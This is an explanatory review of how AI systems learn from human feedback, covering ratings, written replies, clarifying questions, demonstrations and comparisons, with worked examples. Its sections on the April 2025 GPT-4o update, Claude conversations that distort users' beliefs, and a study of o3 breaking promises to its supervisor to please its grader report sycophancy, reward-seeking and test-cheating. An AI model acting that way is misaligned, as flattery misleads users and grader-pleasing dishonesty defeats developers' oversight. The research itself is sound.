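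Li, Pan and colleagues report strong results on two collections of feedback, one of them simulated. The division is sensible, but it relies on the original version of the model being trained to sort the replies, and that version may misjudge them. The division also doesn't fully solve the problem of differing personal tastes, which doesn't arise for a hand with a single owner. The Specialist is given the request and the answer but not the user's identity, so it can learn that kitchen analogies suit a certain kind of question, but not that one user wants them and another doesn't.

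### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sorting complaints helps only if users' reactions are a good guide to what the model should do. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that became known for its flattery. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. "Sycophancy" is the usual term for telling people what they want to hear. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

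ChatGPT's models learn from several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added another, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes the ratings probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

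Each of the changes had looked beneficial by itself. Suppose, for example, that the reward is a weighted average of quality and approval. A frank answer scores 1 for quality and 0.7 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.8 and 0.95. If approval has a weight of 30%, the frank answer gets the higher reward, 0.91 to 0.845. At 40% it is still ahead, 0.88 to 0.86, but at 50% the flattering answer leads, 0.875 to 0.85. Starting from 30%, two changes that each add ten points to the weight of approval would therefore look safe when tested separately, but together they would make the reward favor the flattering answer.

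The tests before release also relied partly on approval. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used the system. The users seemed to like it, and the standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company overruled them because of the positive signals from users. Those signals couldn't show whether the model had become too good at winning approval. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy and let such problems block a release even when the user numbers look good.

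These accounts come from the company responsible, which calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. The researchers used a program to search more than 500,000 rated interactions for signs that the conversation could distort the user's beliefs, make value judgements for them or take over personal decisions. Claude might, for example, confirm a user's belief that they were being persecuted or write every message they sent to a partner. In a larger sample of ordinary conversations, the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. But interactions with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

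This suggests that training a model to raise its share of thumbs-up would do little to discourage such answers. It doesn't prove that people prefer them, since nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, and people who rate answers are self-selected.

### Models that side with their grader

A sycophantic model gives users what they approve of. A model can also learn to try to satisfy whatever is grading it, even against the wishes of its users and developers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model acts the same as a well-behaved one as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

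To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader by training two copies on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that values honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. If the copies behave differently, the model's behaviour depends on which preference belongs to the grader and which to the leadership.

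They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A late version broke it 87% of the time in the first case and 9% in the second, so its honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

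The same trend appeared in more neutral choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or developers, on average across 14 coding tests. Their behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents set only users against developers, which suggests that training had made them more sensitive to the grader in particular, not to instructions in general. Training that taught another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

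Højmark and colleagues' explanation is that working out what the grader rewards helps in almost every task, so more training makes a model more likely to learn to do it. Adding new kinds of task may not prevent this, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards earns full reward on those too. But the experiments concern artificial beliefs and versions of a model that OpenAI never released in that form, and the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. The grader was also automatic, so the study provides only indirect evidence about whether training on thumbs-up ratings has the same effect.

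### Better information, or more ways to please

Richer feedback might reduce both problems. A user who gives a thumbs-up could mean "that solved it" or "that made me feel clever", and a written comment can make clear which. Users can also ask for less flattery. One of Kleine Buening and colleagues' simulated users disliked openings such as "Good question", which a thumbs-down could not have conveyed.

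With self-distillation, the model also learns from what the user's next message says, such as a correction. It isn't scored on how pleased the message sounds, so it has no direct incentive to steer the conversation towards compliments.

The same process works just as well when the user asks for something harmful. Someone who replies "stop disagreeing with me" is giving clear, specific feedback, and a model that learns from it will disagree less. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish well-meant replies from manipulative ones, and that users could gradually steer a model towards unsafe behaviour. They suggest adding principles to the prompt that tell the model how to interpret feedback, but don't test this. Learning from comments has already caused problems in one system, where Luo and colleagues' model kept shortening its answers because concise ones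 earned praise.

Knowing more about users can also help a model please them. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence that this happens generally. A model could exploit smiles, glances or mouse movements even more easily if they became rewards, because people don't give them deliberately and may not notice what won their approval.

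Højmark and colleagues' experiment gives a further reason for doubt. Their documents stated in plain language what the company's leadership wanted, yet the late version of o3 still mostly did what it predicted the grader would reward. Richer channels can give a model better information about what people want, but training determines whether it acts on that information. If people explain their wishes in words and then train the model to earn high ratings, the explanation may only help it predict what they will rate highly.

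None of these studies involved training the same model on ratings and on replies and comparing the results, so they can't show which makes it more sycophantic. They do suggest that the care behind a judgement matters as well as its form. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had it pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 requests that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement. Its picks were no more likely to take over that judgement than answers chosen at random, but hardly less likely. That is a better result than the thumbs data would suggest, even though the reward model's feedback was still just a number.

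The timing of people's judgements may matter too. Users who had sent a message Claude wrote for them and then regretted it gave far fewer thumbs-up than average. A rating given as soon as Claude wrote the message would have missed that regret. But waiting helps only if people eventually notice the harm. Users who had come to believe something false with Claude's encouragement, and had in some cases acted on it, gave more thumbs-up than average.

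## The view that the learner should ask and the person should answer

People give ratings, replies and corrections after a machine has acted, and they have to guess what information it still lacks. An owner who tells a robot hand to "take it by the handle" can't see which mugs the hand will apply this to. If the hand can't ask, it has to pick an interpretation and wait for the next complaint. If it could ask "Only when it's full?", the owner could answer in a second.

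On this view, the problem is that teaching runs only one way, whatever the channel. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, point out that rewards carry little information and demonstrations take much effort. People also often supply both before training begins, when they know least about what would help the learner. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, argue that AI agents and their users need two-way communication to catch misunderstandings before the agent does something irreversible.

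### A game in which only the person knows the goal

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe teaching as a game for two players, a human and a robot. Both see the state of the world *s* and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*<sub>H</sub>, *a*<sub>R</sub>; θ). Here θ stands for what the person wants. Only the human knows θ, while the robot starts with a probability for each value it could have. The best pair of policies is the one that maximises

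$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\Big]$$

The robot's aim is always to earn as much reward as possible for the human. It doesn't take over the human's desires, so a robot that learns its owner wants coffee in the morning makes coffee but doesn't want any itself. Teaching, asking and answering are all useful because the human gains from whatever the robot learns, so nobody has to program them in as goals.

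Suppose the owner of a prosthetic hand wants one of eleven equally likely grips for a new object, and the hand and its owner each lose one point for every wrong grasp. If the hand tries the grips in turn, they each lose five points on average. If the hand can ask "Which grip?" and they each lose only one point for the exchange, the best policies are for the hand to ask and the owner to answer.

People can also convey information through what they do, and performing a task well is not always the best way to teach it. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two office supplies while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If they ignore the robot, they make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot assumes that people make whatever they like best, so it concludes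 that the value of a paperclip is between 0 and 0.5. It uses the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they earn 0.02 less, but the robot concludes that they like both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

Simulations of larger tasks gave similar results. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that a robot in a simulated kitchen learned faster from a human who signalled which recipe she wanted than from one who acted as if she were alone.

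The model leaves out much of what makes teaching hard, though. Leike and colleagues object that an efficient solution might be for the user to transmit θ, after which both players would use ordinary reinforcement learning. The example with eleven grips works more or less this way. People can easily name a grip, but they can't recite all their preferences, and the model doesn't show how to communicate them. The best pair of policies also requires the two players to have coordinated perfectly beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is infeasible because nobody can program the human.

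### Agents that developed their own questions

Woodward and colleagues got around the coordination problem by training two agents together and then replacing one with a person. A "principal" and an "assistant" moved around a small grid of squares, collecting objects of two kinds. Both agents gained a point for each object of the right kind and lost one for each of the wrong kind. Only the principal knew which kind was right. The assistant saw no rewards during an episode, and neither agent could send messages, so they could communicate only by moving.

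In the first experiment, a trained principal-assistant pair averaged 4.6 points in ten steps, compared with 4.0 for a principal trained to work alone and 4.9 when the assistant also knew the goal. When the principal lost 0.4 points for each move, the pair still scored 3.6, of which the assistant earned 3.2. The principal mostly used a move or two to show which objects it wanted, and the assistant could learn even from the principal staying still.

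The agents behaved differently when they could see only the squares next to them. The assistant followed the principal until a move revealed the goal, then went off to collect objects. In another version, the assistant knew the goal in half of the episodes, and the principal received a small penalty for moving, so the principal had reason not to reveal the goal unprompted. An assistant that didn't know the goal moved to where the principal could see the assistant. The principal went to look at the object and took one more step towards it only if the assistant should collect it. In effect, the assistant asked a question and the principal answered yes or no.

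In the last experiment, ten people unfamiliar with the research took the principal's role in a game of collecting lemons or plums. Each played 20 games with an assistant and 20 alone.

| Players | Average score |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 3.8 |
| Person with assistant | 4.2 |
| Trained principal with assistant | 4.6 |

The assistant pursued the wrong fruit in 12% of the games with people. In the remaining games the score was 4.7, so nearly all of the shortfall came from misreading what the person wanted. Woodward and colleagues attribute this to the two agents having adapted too closely to each other during training, forming conventions that a new human partner doesn't know. In one of the earlier experiments, for example, each pair always set off in the same direction, but the direction differed from pair to pair.

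The human participants also never tried the question-and-answer version, so their trials did not show that anyone would understand the assistant's questions. The trials showed only that an assistant could tell from a stranger's movements which of two goals the person had, which is a single bit of information.

### Assistants for houses and pictures

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of game to building houses in Minecraft, where players place and break blocks. Only the person, not the assistant, sees the plan of the house. There are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible plans, so identifying one would take over 1,300 bits if they were all equally likely. Real houses are far easier to guess because they have walls, roofs and considerable symmetry.

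An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm hardly helped. Most of the blocks it placed early on were wrong and reduced its reward, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a search program uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions. Training required a simulated partner that behaved like a person. The most useful one combined planning with imitation of five people recorded in 18 sessions.

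Human players then built the same house with different assistants and rated how helpful each was on a scale of 1 to 5. AssistanceZero averaged 3.1, an assistant trained to imitate a human helper 1.7, and an expert human helper 4.0. Players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero broke the others.

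Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the usual training on human ratings discourages questions, because people rate one response at a time and a question doesn't yet give them what they asked for. Such training can also reward a model for fooling the rater, whereas the reward in their game depends on the real plan. But this works because the training program can check every block against the plan, and nobody has such a plan for what an actual user wants. They compared AssistanceZero only with imitation, not with training on ratings, which was hard to apply to the game.

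AssistanceZero does not ask questions in words. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to ask better questions before it generates a picture. The researchers started with detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between 1 and 15 details from each, and had another model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. A simulated user knew the full description but revealed only what the assistant asked about. The assistant's reward was the share of removed details that appeared in its final description.

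When the assistants could ask one question per missing detail, the untrained one recovered 28% of the details and the trained one 78%. When they couldn't ask questions, the untrained one recovered 15% and the trained one 14%, so training had improved the questions rather than the guesses.

The researchers then tested both assistants with 76 people in a study whose plans they had published in advance. In each of 456 rounds, a participant looked at a photograph, described it, and answered questions for as long as they liked while the assistant prepared a picture to match.

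| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Seconds | 534 | 440 |
| Gain in the picture's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last row shows how much closer the questions brought the picture to the photograph, on a scale where 1 means identical. The gain nearly doubled, though it was small in both cases. People answered fewer questions but read and wrote more words, and still finished sooner. Counting only the questions would therefore exaggerate the saving.

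This is also a good use of reward. The assistant needed many graded conversations to learn how to ask, but a program supplied all the grades. Real users only had to answer its questions, and each answer could convey far more than a thumbs-up.

Some assistants in everyday use already ask questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stops to ask more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic trains it to ask when a task is ambiguous, but cautions that it may ask needlessly or at the wrong moment.

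### When a question is worth asking

M R and colleagues' trained assistants learned what to ask better than when to stop asking. When allowed to choose, they usually stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the missing details.

Decision theorists have had a rule for this since the 1960s. A question is worth asking if the expected improvement in the result exceeds the cost of asking. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language models. Let *U*(θ, *a*) be how well action *a* suits a person who wants θ, and *p*(*y*) the probability that they give answer *y* to question *q*. The value of the question is then

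$$\text{VoI}(q)=\sum_y p(y)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(\theta,a)\mid y]\;-\;\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(\theta,a)]$$

The first term is the result the agent can expect if it hears the answer before choosing, and the second is the best it can expect if it acts now. If *c* is the penalty for asking, the agent asks the question with the highest VoI(*q*) − *c*, or acts if that value is not above zero.

Suppose a hand estimates an 80% chance that its owner wants a mug held round the body and a 20% chance that they want it held by the handle. Asking incurs a loss of 0.5. If the mug is empty, a wrong grip incurs a loss of 1, because the hand has to try again. If it doesn't ask, it should grip the body, with an expected loss of 0.2. A truthful answer would remove that loss, so the question is worth 0.2. This is less than the loss from asking, so the hand should pick up the mug without asking.

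If the mug is full of hot coffee, gripping the body when the owner wanted the handle might instead carry a loss of 10. Gripping the body then has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, while taking the handle has a lower expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The question is therefore worth 0.8, and the hand should ask. If the owner is on a phone call and interrupting carries a loss of 1, the hand should take the handle without asking.

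The answer carries 0.72 bits in both cases, but it is worth four times as much when the mug is full. An agent that asks whenever it is uncertain enough would treat the two mugs alike. High stakes don't always justify a question either, because the agent may have a safe option, such as using the handle here.

Dong and colleagues had language models estimate all the probabilities and tested the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives to each task. However, they chose the penalties for asking questions and didn't measure how much a question burdens a real person. The method also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful mainly because it leads to a better one.

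Giving every question the same penalty is too simple. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) adds penalties for questions that are hard to read and for those the agent could have avoided. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) also cites earlier experiments in which the timing of an interruption affected how well people did their task. A question could disrupt someone more while they are pouring from a kettle than before they start.

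### Asking when progress stalls

A robot that is still learning to move may have no sensible probabilities to put into such a formula. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and J H, 2025) proposes a simpler rule called SPARQ. The robot tracks its progress, such as its distance from the object it should grasp. It asks for help if progress gets clearly worse or doesn't improve for a set number of steps, as long as it has questions left in its budget and has waited long enough since the last one. The teacher answers with a better action.

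They tested this on a simulated robot arm learning to pick up a cube, with a program as the teacher.

| When the robot asks | Final success | Share of budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% |
| When progress stalls (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% |

SPARQ used half as much help as constant asking, but so did asking at random. The experiment therefore shows that the robot didn't need constant help, but it doesn't show that SPARQ picks good moments to ask. Muraleedharan and J H attribute this to the simplicity of the task, in which help is useful at almost any moment. They also report that SPARQ learned faster and more steadily than random asking and spread its questions more evenly. The even spacing may matter to a person who would otherwise get questions in bursts, but no people took part in the experiment.

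Lack of progress is also a poor guide to what someone wants. A hand can make steady progress towards a grip its owner dislikes, and SPARQ would not prompt it to ask.

### What people don't know, and what questions do to them

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person knows θ from the start. M R and colleagues' participants nearly did, since they had the photograph in front of them throughout. The researchers acknowledge that people who delegate a task often have uncertain or changing preferences and may want the assistant to make some of the decisions. For example, someone who has never used a prosthetic hand can't say which grip will feel secure on a wet glass, so it is better for the hand to try a grip, or to show two, than to ask for a description.

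This objection limits which questions are useful, but it doesn't justify a return to one-way teaching. Claude Code's most common reason for stopping, at 35%, is to offer the user a choice between approaches. AssistanceZero builds something and lets the player correct it. In both cases, the person reacts to something the machine chose to show them.

That choice gives the machine influence over what it hears. If it asks "By the handle or round the body?", an owner with a sore wrist has no obvious way to answer "from below". The rule for when to ask can make this worse, because it counts only the answers the agent can foresee. Dong and colleagues restricted their agents to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions to keep the calculation manageable. An open question such as "How would you like me to hold this?" can reveal a wish the agent had never considered, but for that reason the agent can't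 work out in advance what the answer will be worth.

Questions can also make people less careful. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment in which 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or renting a flat. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before answering. Each person saw three answers, two of which broke a requirement in the instructions. For example, someone who needed a lock within a week might say they wanted to install it themselves, and the assistant would recommend a lock they could install but that took two weeks to arrive.

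People who had answered questions accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39% for the others. They also spent less time reading the answers (55 seconds versus 81), but were more satisfied with the assistant and felt it understood them better.

Some of this extra acceptance was reasonable. The assistant had used people's replies, so its answers suited them better, whereas without questions it picked between the options at random. That could also explain why people accepted more of the correct answers when the assistant asked questions (76%) than when it didn't (61%). But people who answered questions reported only 23% of errors on topics the assistant had asked about, compared with 37% of errors on other topics. Being asked about the installation seems to have reassured them that the assistant had got it right.

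If people are happier with an assistant simply because it asked them something, any company that trains an assistant on users' ratings could end up rewarding questions that don't improve the answer. M R and colleagues avoided this problem by rewarding their assistant for the details it recovered, which they could count only because they had removed those details themselves.

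## Which channel tells the machine most for the effort it asks of people

M R and colleagues' study showed that counting only the questions people answer can exaggerate how much effort a machine saves them. Comparisons between whole channels have the same problem. A demonstration can convey far more than a key press, but it takes longer, and people may do it badly. Someone who thinks reward is enough can accept that richer signals could carry more information but doubt that they carry more per minute when the person giving them is tired or clumsy.

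To settle this, researchers need a common measure for signals as different as a shove and a thumbs-up.

### Every signal as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every signal as a choice from a set of options. Someone who demonstrates a grasp could have demonstrated any other, and someone who switches a robot off could have left it running. The better an option serves the person's goal, the more likely they are to choose it:

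$$P(c\mid r,\mathcal C)=\frac{e^{\beta\, r(g(c))}}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal C} e^{\beta\, r(g(c'))}}$$

Here 𝒞 is the set of options, *c* is the one the person chose, *r* is the reward function that expresses their goal, and *g*(*c*) is the behaviour that *c* stands for. A demonstration stands for itself, whereas "avoid the rug" stands for all the routes that miss the rug, so its reward is the average of their rewards. The rationality parameter β describes how reliably the person chooses well. When β is 0 they choose at random, and as it grows they pick the best option more often. Christiano and colleagues' formula for choosing between two video clips is the case with two options and a β of 1.

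The machine then uses the choice to update the probability it gave each goal. It multiplies each probability by the chance that someone with that goal would have made this choice, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a prosthetic hand assigns equal probability to three ways its owner might want it to hold a mug: round the body, by the handle or from below. The right grip is worth 1 and the others 0. Let β be 2.08, which makes the owner eight times as likely to choose an option worth 1 as one worth 0.

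In a comparison, the hand shows the body grip and the handle grip, and the owner picks the handle. An owner who wants the handle grip would pick it eight times in nine, and one who wants the body grip would pick it once in nine. An owner who wants the mug held from below likes neither option and would pick the handle half the time. In a demonstration, the owner can steer the hand into any of the three grips and chooses the handle. An owner who wants the handle grip would choose it eight times in ten, and owners who want either of the other grips would choose it once in ten.

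| Goal | Before | After the comparison | After the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round the body | 33% | 7% | 10% |
| By the handle | 33% | 59% | 80% |
| From below | 33% | 33% | 10% |

The comparison carries 0.33 bits and the demonstration 0.66. The comparison also tells the hand nothing about the grip it left out.

A person can tell the machine more by choosing from a larger set, because the choice rules out more alternatives. If a grasp consists of ten two-way decisions, there are 1,024 possible grasps, and picking one rules out the other 1,023.

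| Signal | Options | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" or "bad" | 2 | 1 bit |
| Comparison of two grasps | 2 | 1 bit |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 10 | 3.3 bits |
| Correction that changes one choice, or none | 11 | 3.5 bits |
| Demonstration | 1,024 | 10 bits |

A signal reaches its limit only if every option was equally likely beforehand and the person makes no mistakes.

The machine chooses the options in a comparison, but in a demonstration or a correction it has to assume what the options were. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can lead it to the wrong goal. For example, an owner may demonstrate a pinch because they don't know the hand can make a fist, and the machine would infer that they dislike fists. Even a "bad" has to be interpreted. Because people tend to judge a robot against what they expected of it, Jeon and colleagues treat a "bad" as a choice of the expected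 behaviour over the actual one.

Since every signal is evidence about the same goals, a machine can combine them by multiplying the probabilities. It can also calculate which kind of feedback it expects to learn most from and ask for that. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were the best choice early on, when the machine knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) proves that a robot that collects demonstrations first and then picks its comparison questions learns at least as much as one that does the reverse. The robot can adapt its questions, but not the demonstrations, to what it already knows.

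### When people choose badly

Starting with demonstrations is good advice only if people can demonstrate reasonably well. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) simulated people with different levels of rationality (β) teaching a machine to navigate small grids of coloured squares. The machine could ask for a demonstration, a comparison or an emergency stop. It learned most from demonstrations when β was high and from comparisons when β was low, even though the simulated person was equally rational at both.

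They explain that a large set contains many options that give no information about the goal, and a careless person often picks one. We can illustrate this by adding 97 clumsy grasps to the mug example, all worth 0 to every owner, such as knocking the mug over. The table shows how many bits each signal carries on average.

| Signal | β = 2.08 | β = 6.91 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two of the three grips | 0.33 | 0.66 |
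| Demonstration, three options | 0.66 | 1.56 |
| Demonstration, 100 options | 0.06 | 1.42 |

With β at 2.08, 91% of demonstrations are clumsy grasps that give the hand no information, and a comparison gives more than five times as much information as a demonstration. Comparisons prevent most of the owner's mistakes because the hand has already removed the useless options. With β at 6.91, the owner is 1,000 times as likely to choose the right grip as any particular wrong one, and a demonstration gives more than twice as much information as a comparison.

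However, the point where the advantage switches depends on how the designer counts the options. The formula gives each clumsy grasp its own probability, so listing 970 of them instead of 97 would make the same owner look much clumsier. To find out which signal is better for a real person, researchers have to measure how often that person makes mistakes with a particular set of controls.

The machine's estimate of β also matters. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does much more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the owner wants the handle grip but slips and demonstrates the body grip, with only the three grips as options. If the hand assumes a β of 2.08, it still gives the handle a 10% chance, and a few more demonstrations will correct the error. If it assumes 6.91, it gives the handle only 0.1%. Underestimating β slows learning but leaves the hand less confident in a mistake.

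People's errors can be systematic rather than random, so Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with biases. Estimating β from their behaviour helped when they were short-sighted or focused on the most intense moments, but not when they were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen.

The researchers then tested seven real people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known reward functions. Estimating β separately for the two kinds of feedback improved what the machine learned from demonstrations, and helped especially when the machine could choose which kind to use. People answered the comparisons almost perfectly, which left little room to improve what the machine learned from them. But Ghosal and colleagues deliberately made demonstrating hard by giving people slippery controls, so the study can't show that people are generally worse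 at it. The researchers also treated every request as equally demanding, and left differences in time and mental effort to future work.

### Six kinds of feedback from simulated teachers

The broadest comparison so far, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025), involved no human participants. The researchers trained reward models on six kinds of feedback, then used those models to train agents on ten tasks. In six tasks, the agent controlled a simulated body that had to run, hop or swim. In three it drove a car in traffic, and in one it used a robot arm to sweep an object into place.

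The feedback came from each task's true reward function and from expert agents trained on it:

- Ratings scored a short stretch of behaviour from 1 to 10.
- Comparisons picked the better of two stretches.
- Demonstrations showed an expert agent at work.
- Corrections paired a poor stretch with an expert's better one from the same starting point.
- Descriptions gave a score to a whole group of similar situations and actions.
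- Descriptive preferences said which of two such groups was better.

With 10,000 pieces of error-free feedback of each kind, descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, though demonstrations worked best for swimming. In three tasks, agents trained on some kinds of feedback did as well as the experts. In others, including swimming and a four-legged walker, agents trained on any kind of feedback did much worse than those trained on the true reward. Comparisons, the usual choice for language models, had no general advantage.

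Metz and colleagues then added increasing amounts of random error. Reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost the most accuracy, while those trained on descriptions held up best. Those trained on demonstrations changed less but had matched the true reward less closely to begin with. However, a reward model's accuracy poorly predicted how well the agent would do. In one task, a simulated humanoid came close to expert performance with a reward model that hardly tracked the true reward. Moderate error sometimes helped, particularly with corrections, perhaps because it stopped the model from giving too much weight to tiny differences.

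Averaging the reward models from all six kinds of feedback gave mixed results. In a running task, the combination matched the best single kind, but in a walking task it did no better than the six kinds did on average. In earlier trials, combinations did better when they left out corrections, which had performed worst alone.

These results don't show that people should give descriptions. A simulated description is an exact number for a small region of the task, and 10,000 of them cover all the behaviour in the data. Each also concerns a single step, whereas a rating covers up to 50 steps and doesn't show which of them were good. No person could describe a humanoid's joint movements that way, or demonstrate them. The same number of signals can also take different amounts of effort. If a comparison takes four seconds and a correction half a minute, 10,000 comparisons take 11 hours and 10,000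 corrections take 83.

### Seconds and mental effort

In the mug example with 100 options and a β of 6.91, a demonstration carries 2.2 times as much information as a comparison, so it is the better use of the owner's time only if it takes less than 2.2 times as long. Few studies have measured the quantities needed for this calculation. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 robot studies with real participants. Eight counted the pieces of feedback, five measured mental load and two checked whether the feedback was correct.

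Most of the available timings are for people rating items or comparing them. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people took 27.3 seconds to rate a painting and 10.7 seconds to choose between paintings. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants took about 10 seconds to rate how well a caption fitted an image, and comparisons were only slightly faster. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) found that people scored translations faster when they saw two side by side. Showing more than two didn't increase speed further, but scores were most consistent with three.

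Slower answers can give the machine more information per minute if each one carries more. A rating on a five-point scale can carry up to 2.3 bits, while a comparison can carry at most one. If the painting ratings used such a scale, they could provide up to 5.1 bits per minute, almost the same as the maximum of 5.6 for comparisons. The caption ratings did use a five-point scale and could provide up to about 14 bits per minute, roughly twice the maximum for comparisons. The actual amounts depend on how consistently people answer. The caption raters often had to reread a caption to decide what a 3 meant, and they agreed with one another less on ratings than on comparisons.

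With robots, the controls can matter as much as the kind of feedback. *DexDirect* (2026) compared three ways of demonstrating a task to a robot arm and hand. Operators who moved the arm directly reported an average workload of 2.01, compared with 3.08 and 3.81 for two remote-control systems. Moving the arm took physical effort, but it spared operators the mental work of translating their own movements into the robot's. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) timed demonstrations given by hand guidance, joystick and gestures. Neither study compares demonstrations with another kind of feedback.

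Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) made that comparison in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*. They had 144 people teach in four ways. Half worked on landing a simulated spacecraft, by flying it themselves with four controls, giving a landing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choosing the better of two landings, or marking the best part of one. The other half did the equivalent with image captions. To measure mental load, the researchers had participants press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink, since people react more slowly when their minds are busy. They also asked how much effort each method took.

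Koppol and colleagues found that demonstrating was among the least demanding methods, along with the thumbs, even though it had by far the most possible responses and they had expected the load to rise with that number. Marking the best part was the most demanding and the hardest to use in both tasks. People giving a demonstration simply do the task, so they can choose from a huge set of options without considering each one. This is encouraging for richer channels, but the demonstrations were short and simple, and the study measured the burden on people, not how much a machine learned from them.

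Marking parts of a long answer adds little to the time it takes to judge it. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, had people compare pairs of long answers from a language model with eight billion parameters. Choosing the better answer took 419 seconds on average. Also highlighting the passages they liked or disliked, with reasons picked mostly from a list, raised the average to 455 seconds, an increase of 9%. People spend most of that time reading and thinking, so they can add the details quickly once they have formed a judgement.

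CH-Wang and colleagues then had the language model rewrite the disliked passages one at a time, and trained it to prefer each new version to the one before. In human comparisons, the resulting model had an Elo rating, a score borrowed from chess, of 1634, compared with 1465 for a model trained on the plain choices. On the usual scale, that gap means the first model would win about 73% of the time, though the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points. The method produced more training pairs from the same people, but this explains little of the gain, since the rating was still 1620 when the number of pairs was cut to match.

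Explaining a judgement aloud took roughly five times as long as making it in *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 32 trained annotators chose between chatbot answers, or declared them equal, then watched a replay and talked through their reasons. A language model predicted each person's new choices from up to eight of their earlier ones.

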